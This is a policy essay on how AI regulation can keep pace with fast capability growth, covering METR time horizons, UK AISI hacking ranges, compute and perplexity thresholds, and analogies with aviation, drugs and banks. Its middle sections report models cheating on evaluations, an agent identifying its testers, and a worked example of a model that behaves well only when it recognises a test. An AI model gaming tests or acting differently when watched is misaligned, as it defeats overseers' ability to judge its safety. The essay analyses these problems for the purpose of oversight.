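The best-known measure of progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. Human time is used here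 as a measure of a task's difficulty, and the AI usually finishes several times faster than a person.

If this length doubles every *d* months, a delay of *L* months multiplies it by 2^(*L*/*d*). The table applies the formula to four delays.

| Delay | Growth if task length doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 30-day review | 10% | 19% |
| 90-day review | 34% | 67% |
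| 24-month law | 11-fold | 64-fold |
| Four-year presidential term | 116-fold | 4,096-fold |

A president who kept all of a predecessor's rules would therefore still end the term with rules written for much weaker models. The 30-day review in Trump's June 2026 order causes little delay by comparison, since the model under review stays unchanged for only a month while competing models improve.

In March 2025, METR first estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months. In January 2026, it added longer tasks, retested 14 models and found faster growth in recent years (METR, 2026). Two other groups have applied similar methods to hacking. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes work by Lyptus Research, which tested ten security professionals. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability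 advancing?* measures the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time.

| Estimate | Kind of task | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Mostly software | Since 2019 | 196 days (6.4 months) |
| METR | Mostly software | Since 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) |
| METR | Mostly software | Since 2024 | 89 days (2.9 months) |
| Lyptus Research | Hacking | Since 2024 | 5.7 months |
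| UK AISI, February 2026 | Hacking | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months |

UK AISI had estimated the doubling time at eight months as recently as November 2025. Two models it tested after February, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also exceeded the faster trend. The institute could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a new trend.

These numbers are less certain than they look. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, which implies between 114-fold and 23-fold growth over a 24-month delay. METR had also timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. It warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

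Comparing two actual models avoids some guesswork. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes on METR's newer tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had one of about 320 minutes. This is a 91-fold increase in 32 months, all of which fell within the EU's 44-month delay.

But a model that can handle tasks 91 times as long does not have 91 times the ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily. Models therefore progressed from 3.5-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks fairly easily, and the roughly elevenfold growth after that was harder.

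### The network that was supposed to last

UK AISI's 2026 hacking tests show the same speed without any curve fitting. The institute builds simulated company networks and asks models to break into them. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small network with no active defenders. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and finished 22 steps on average. By May, a newer version of the model had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and had also completed the institute's other network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10.

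UK AISI then spent five months building a harder test, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The network had encrypted or signed internal traffic, a separate workstation for administrators and software that looks for attacks. UK AISI deliberately did not plant a way in. Without hints, models had to steal a scrambled version of an administrator's password from the research department's systems.

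The institute published the results on December 1. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) gives the typical times and costs, and *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur) gives the success rates.

| OpenAI model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
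| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Even at the median cost per attempt, $10,000 would pay for almost 60 attempts, so the cost would deter few criminals.

UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) stresses that the testers had switched off the safeguards in the public versions. Nobody was watching the simulated network for intruders, and a Windows feature that protects passwords was off because it did not work well there. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems from the start, though they still had no login credentials. Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organization.

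These conditions make it hard to predict what would happen to a real company. They matter less when comparing models, because GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the same network and failed every time.

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra with safeguards on September 3, so customers had been using it for almost three months before the result showed that it could pass the test. Models that anyone can download trail the best closed ones on hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, according to UK AISI. If that gap held, a downloadable model could match GPT-6 Astra at hacking between January and April 2027, soon after the new Congress starts work. UK AISI cautions that the gap does not predict whether downloadable models will reproduce the latest jumps in ability.

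### Thresholds and tests that go out of date

Most legislators have defined which models a law covers by the computing power used to train them. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26, as Biden's earlier executive order did.

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months, with an interval of five to 14 months. If that rate continued, by December 2026 a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations in October 2023, when Biden signed his order, using about 1/27 of the computing. That is roughly 4 × 10^24 operations, which is below both thresholds.

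The threshold also covers more models every year. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted over 30 models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a level that very few had reached when EU negotiators settled on it. The Commission can adjust the number or add a smaller model to the list, but only after it notices the need.

A model can also do better by working longer on a problem, so its performance no longer depends only on training. UK AISI found that raising the limit on how much computing agents can use during a test changes which tasks they can solve and how fast frontier AI seems to advance. A law that counts only training operations leaves out this additional computing.

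Governments can use test scores instead of computing power to decide which models a rule covers, and Trump's June order relies on a secret set of scores. But tests become outdated too. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles meant to show how efficiently a system learns, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% when it ran inside OpenAI's own software. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that it scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software. A rule covering every model that scored above 80% would have applied to Astra if the tester used OpenAI's software, but not if the tester used the standard software.

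UK AISI's shorter hacking tasks are almost too easy to measure the best AI models. The institute can still calculate a time horizon only because it limits each model to 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) per task. Without the limit, the best models succeed too often for it to fit the curve that the calculation needs.

Cheating makes scores even harder to interpret. In June 2026 METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated on some tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports three possible answers:

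- about 11 hours, if cheating counts as failure
- about 71 hours, if the testers leave out the runs with cheating
- more than 270 hours, if cheating counts as success

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. UK AISI found cheating in all of its own cyber capability evaluations.

Some evidence suggests that models can also work out where they are. In April UK AISI put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sealed environment and tried to hide who was running it. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred a staff member's identity and reconstructed part of the institute's research schedule. An agent that can do this could probably also tell when it is being tested.

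Suppose a model would misbehave in 10% of real situations but behaves perfectly whenever it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 60% of tests, testers will see it misbehave in 4% of them. If a later version recognizes 95%, the figure falls to 0.5%. An overseer that required a rate below 1% would reject the first version and approve the second, although customers would be no safer.

Testing takes time as well. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a single model with tasks it already has, and the Zero Energy test took months to build. Nat Purser, who works on US policy at a research institute that supports mandatory audits, told AP that models are getting harder to oversee as they become more powerful.

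### Is progress about to get faster?

Doubling times describe past progress, and AI companies increasingly use AI to do their research. If that speeds up the research, the gap between models and rules will widen faster than the table above suggests.

The best evidence that AI is speeding up its own development comes from Anthropic, where METR staff spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 interviewing employees and examining internal data. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on a combined benchmark had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was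 not the cause, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and it saw no significant bottleneck ahead.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The estimate also depends on the method used. Other reasonable choices gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times the old rate, and including every developer's models gave 1.4 times.

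OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, so the length of task they could complete at that modest success rate more than doubled in seven months. OpenAI still describes humans as central to its research.

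Google DeepMind is the main counterexample. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* describes an October 2026 report in which the company found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

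Skeptics also doubt that benchmarks reflect real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that internal data from OpenAI and Google show agents handling much shorter tasks than METR's trend implies, and that the gap is growing. OpenAI's data support the first claim, since its agents fail more than half the time on tasks of two to four hours, while METR's benchmark puts the best models beyond 16 hours.

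METR has found a similar weakness. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks to the benchmark in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models improve fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, which do not include choosing what to research next.

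Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, says the Anthropic study made him expect AI to take over AI research sooner. It also made him less sure that progress would then keep accelerating, because researchers could run short of computing power for experiments. That seems a fair reading of the evidence. AI has probably sped up research at Anthropic and may be doing so elsewhere, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much or for how long.

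Uncertainty about the doubling time matters far more for slow rules than for quick ones. If the doubling time fell from four months to two, growth over the course of a 24-month law would be 4,096-fold instead of 64-fold. If it rose to eight months, growth would be only eightfold. Over a 30-day review, growth would range from 9% to 41% across the same doubling times. That difference hardly matters to a tester with a month to work, but legislators can't know how much growth to plan for.

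Another way to narrow the gap is to slow the technology down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to do this on September 12, 2026, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the idea, while Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it. METR measured Anthropic's acceleration during the same weeks. In early December a campaign group called Irreplaceable began pressing for a halt to all frontier development. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told AP that a halt would give Congress time to write good legislation. If Congress moved as fast as the EU did after ChatGPT's release, the halt would have to last at least about 20 months for a law to enter into force.

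## Which kinds of rules cope best with fast change?

Nobody writing a law in 2027 can list what models will be able to do in 2030, so the law needs a way to change after it passes. Legislators can choose from at least five designs.

| Design | Example | Who updates it, and how fast | How a new leader could weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed technical requirement | A threshold of 10^26 training operations | Legislators, often over years | By not enforcing it, or by getting the law changed |
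| Broad duty, with details in an agency's standards | The EU's duty to reduce systemic risks | Officials, in weeks for guidance and a year or more for a binding rule | By issuing weaker standards |
| Rule attached to a company | California's extra duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue | Legislators, but it seldom needs updating | By not checking |
| Conditional rule, which applies when a test shows a set ability | Trump's voluntary review of models that do well on a secret hacking test | Whoever writes the test, in months | By choosing an easier test |
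| Law that expires unless renewed | The fees that drug companies pay for US reviews | Legislators, at each deadline | By letting it lapse |

### One model under five laws

In March 2028, a hypothetical developer with $2 billion in annual revenue finishes a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations. Part of that training was reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for successful attempts at programming tasks. Nobody has noticed that the model can also break into the software that runs hospital equipment. Staff have used it inside the company for three weeks and plan to release it in April.

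A fixed threshold of 10^26 operations would not cover this model. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill with this threshold from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. The bill would require developers to submit any model above the threshold to the Energy Department for testing. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution.

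Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on December 4 that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than the threshold of 10^26 operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese news report. He said that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) noted that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to exceed the threshold.

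Anthropic now recommends a threshold of 10^25, which would cover the hospital-hacking model. In October, David Sacks objected that a draft bill using that threshold would eventually cover start-ups far from the frontier (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He is probably right, since more models pass any fixed threshold every year.

A broad duty to find and reduce serious risks would cover the model whatever its size, but it is difficult to settle how hard the company has to look. If the agency's 2027 standard lists tests on office networks but none on medical devices, the company can pass them all and argue that it complied. The agency could issue new guidance within weeks of learning about the problem, but hospitals might already be dealing with attacks by then. Dario Amodei's November 2026 outline for legislation addresses part of this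 problem by keeping companies liable for harm even when they have followed the safety rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

Rules that apply to a company rather than to a particular model would cover the three weeks of internal use. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act takes this approach, basing audits and assessments on a company's revenue and resources (WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026)). If the law required monitoring of internal models, staff might notice the model probing a device on the company's network. But the law would not determine whether the company could still release the model in April, and a start-up with $30 million in revenue that built the same model would have no duties.

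Congress could settle the question of release with a conditional rule requiring any model that completes a standard simulated attack to stay inside the company until its safeguards pass a second test. The restriction would apply the day the model completed the attack, and nobody could lobby an official to delay it. But the rule works only if someone has thought of the right test. If every simulated attack took place on an office network, this model might score badly and go on sale.

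If the law lasted three years, Congress would not reconsider it until early 2030, so an expiry date would do nothing in March 2028. The law could also lapse when it was most needed. In September 2025 a US law protecting companies that share information about cyberattacks lapsed for about six weeks because of a largely unrelated budget dispute.

Expiry dates work when both the regulator and the industry want the law renewed. Congress has renewed the drug review fees every five years since 1992, under five presidents. Without the money, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would lose reviewers and companies would wait longer for approval, so both want a renewal. AI developers, however, might welcome the end of a safety law. Congress could give them a reason to support renewal by putting the same expiry date on something they want, such as the preemption of state AI laws. If the federal duties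 lapsed, the states could then regulate again.

Of the five, the company-based rule best ensures that somebody is watching, and the conditional rule best sets out what happens when they find something. A law that used both would still need a broad duty for dangers that no test covers.

### Aircraft, drugs and banks

In June 2026 Amodei compared AI models to cars, airplanes and drugs, and said AI regulation should be modeled on agencies like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) (Turan 2026, *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*). The FAA keeps up with new technology partly by letting manufacturers' employees do checks on its behalf. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

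The 737 MAX had new software that could push the nose down if a sensor showed the plane climbing too steeply. Boeing at first let the software move the tail stabilizer by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, then raised the limit to 2.5 degrees after flight tests in 2016. The company later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA officials who decided what airline crews had to learn about the system. Faulty readings from a single sensor set off the software in two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each manufacturer employee who does safety checks on its behalf, and required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems.

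Delegation gave the FAA expertise it could not have hired, but it failed when the design changed and the right officials were not told. An AI developer that retrains a model after an official test should therefore have to report the change, even if it considers the change minor. Aviation's method of measuring risk, however, does not carry over to AI. FAA guidance says a failure that would destroy an airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can estimate that from the failure rates of parts, but nobody can produce a comparable figure for a language model.

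Drug approval is the best evidence that a broad duty can last. Since 1962 US law has required "substantial evidence" that a drug works, from "adequate and well-controlled investigations". The FDA has been able to apply this standard to gene therapies, which nobody could have made in 1962, because a controlled trial can test almost any treatment. The drawback is that trials often take years.

In 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration created a faster route, which approves some drugs on early evidence and requires the company to confirm the benefit later. Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, won approval this way in 2011. A larger trial published in 2019 found no benefit, but the drug stayed on the market until April 2023. An approval that expired automatically unless the second trial succeeded would have ended sooner. AI overseers could use automatic expiry for models released on limited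 evidence, but they couldn't use the same kind of trials, because some models, unlike drugs, behave differently when they detect a test, and a model would be obsolete by the end of a three-year trial.

Bank stress tests come closest to a conditional rule that officials update every year. In 2009, US regulators estimated what a deeper recession would do to the 19 largest banks, published the results and told ten of them to raise a combined $75 billion or so in capital. In 2010, Congress made the tests annual, and the Federal Reserve writes new scenarios each time.

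The 2023 failure of Silicon Valley Bank, which had $209 billion in assets, exposed two weaknesses in these tests. A 2018 law had given the Federal Reserve more discretion over banks of that size, which it used to test them only every other year, and Silicon Valley Bank's first test was not due until 2024. A test might not have helped anyway, because the 2022 scenario assumed that short-term interest rates would stay near zero, while it was rising rates that had cut the value of the bank's bonds.

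Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. Anthropic is now working with outside firms to place auditors in its offices, which its policy official Michael Sellitto compared to bank supervision (Rediff's *Why Anthropic Wants A 'Speed Limit' On AI's Self-Improvement* (2026)). The bank's failure suggests that such auditors need a rule that imposes consequences when warnings go unresolved.

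The parallel with banking breaks down because AI has no common unit for measuring a model's abilities and the strength of its safeguards. A bank's losses and capital are both measured in dollars, so a stress test can show how much more capital the bank needs.

### OpenAI's yardstick

OpenAI has suggested a unit for the first of these. On November 22, 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's scores on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. They wrote that these limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve, and that developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. They called perplexity, used alongside other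 evaluations, the most promising basis for the limits.

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Researchers take passages the model has not seen in training and average the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that came next. The result is called log-perplexity or loss, and lower is better. With natural logarithms, a loss of *L* means the model typically gave the right token a probability of e^(−*L*).

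| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% |

Pachocki's main reason for tracking gains in prediction is that small ones have come with large gains in ability. Benchmarks from GPT-3's time are useless today, but researchers have used perplexity throughout. He expects that AI could start producing fundamental advances in this kind of training as soon as 2027. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they can monitor models better, for example with a successor to the tools that read a model's written reasoning.

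Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and praised loss as a research tool, but argued that it has serious drawbacks as a limit. Loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and misses whatever reinforcement learning adds afterwards. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) gives Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models on an index of general capability that Anthropic uses.

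| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A perplexity limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. It would also have allowed the hypothetical hospital-hacking model if that model's abilities came from reinforcement learning. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, except for GPT-4.5, a larger model, OpenAI's perplexity scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Models learned to reason at length and work as agents in that period, and almost all of that progress came after pretraining.

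Kaplan also thinks companies could easily game the measure. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If one splits the passage into 220 tokens, its average loss per token is 0.91. If the other splits it into 250, its average is 0.80. Measuring loss per character would fix this, but developers could still choose training data that resembles the test passages. Finally, Kaplan argues that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which can teach models to maximize a score instead of doing what their developers want.

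Kaplan is right that perplexity would make a poor limit by itself, but Pachocki had already listed its failure to capture later training among its weaknesses and proposed using "other measurements" too. Perplexity has an advantage over computing power, because it reflects better training methods as well as bigger computers. Kaplan would rely instead on a mixture of benchmarks run after training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, data on how much AI speeds up research, resident auditors, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build the next one. A mixture is harder to game, but it leaves more to the judgment of whoever weighs the results.

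Neither company has decided who that would be. OpenAI's proposal names no number, deadline or arbiter and gives governments no role, as Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026) notes. Limits that companies set together carry the same antitrust risk as the White House accord. Four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google six days after the companies' leaders endorsed a slowdown in September. A statute could remove that risk, but legislators would have to choose the number and decide who may change it.

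### Who should be able to change the rules?

If Congress lets an agency choose the test of AI models' hacking ability, a careful director could add hospital equipment to it within months. The next president's director could remove it just as fast, or write a test that only a critic's model would fail. If Congress wrote the test into the statute, the director could do neither, but the test might be useless to officials by 2030, and only Congress could replace it.

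A common suggestion is to make rules easy to tighten and hard to loosen. This protects the public from a lax leader, but a vindictive one could quickly tighten the rules to punish a company he disliked. Legislators can reduce this danger by requiring any tighter rule to apply to every developer whose model meets the same published criteria. An official who wanted to punish one company would then have to burden its rivals too, including those that support the president.

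**Automatic triggers** take the decision away from officials when the pressure on them is greatest. They can also keep a threshold up to date. For example, a threshold of 10^26 operations in January 2027 could halve every eight months, roughly matching past gains in training efficiency. It would then be 1.25 × 10^25 in January 2029 and about 1.6 × 10^24 in January 2031. Officials could stop the decline only if they published their reasons. To meet Sacks's objection, the law could exempt companies below a certain revenue.

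Amodei's proposed waiting period is another automatic rule. It would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build a more capable one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The wait has a larger effect as research speeds up, without any official having to notice the change and respond. If a new generation takes 240 days to build, a 90-day wait cuts the pace from about 1.5 generations a year to 1.1. If AI shortens the work to 60 days, the same wait cuts the pace from about six generations a year to 2.4. Even if the work took no time, a developer could build only four generations a year.

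Anthropic has committed to a 14-day wait. Sellitto acknowledged that any such rule would need a way to verify compliance, since a company could quietly use the new model internally. Developers might also avoid the wait by calling each improvement a small update, so the law would need a test for what counts as a new model.

**Minimum standards that officials cannot lower** have held up at least once after a change of administration. US energy law bars the Energy Department from weakening efficiency standards for appliances. In January 2001 the outgoing Clinton administration ordered a 30% increase in the minimum efficiency of central air conditioners. The Bush administration cut the increase to 20%, and a federal appeals court restored the higher figure in 2004.

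Efficiency standards are easier to protect from weakening than safety tests, because anyone can see that 20% is less than 30%. It's much harder to tell whether a new hacking test is weaker than the old one, and a law that froze the old test would make companies keep paying for it after it stopped being useful. Congress could instead require the agency to run both tests on models that are already well understood. If the old test flagged four of ten models as dangerous, the new one would have to flag at least those four. A court could check whether it did without deciding which test was better, though passing wouldn't prove that the new test could catch the next dangerous model.

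**Duties to publish** let outsiders make such a comparison. A new leader can still loosen a rule, but critics can show what changed. If an overseer publishes too much, however, a developer can train its next model on the test questions. The Federal Reserve long kept many details of its stress-test models secret for a similar reason. Banks sued in December 2024, arguing that they could not challenge requirements they could not examine, and in October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to publish the models. An AI overseer could publish its criteria in advance and each set of test questions after retiring it. Companies would know what they had to achieve, and researchers could check the agency's past decisions.
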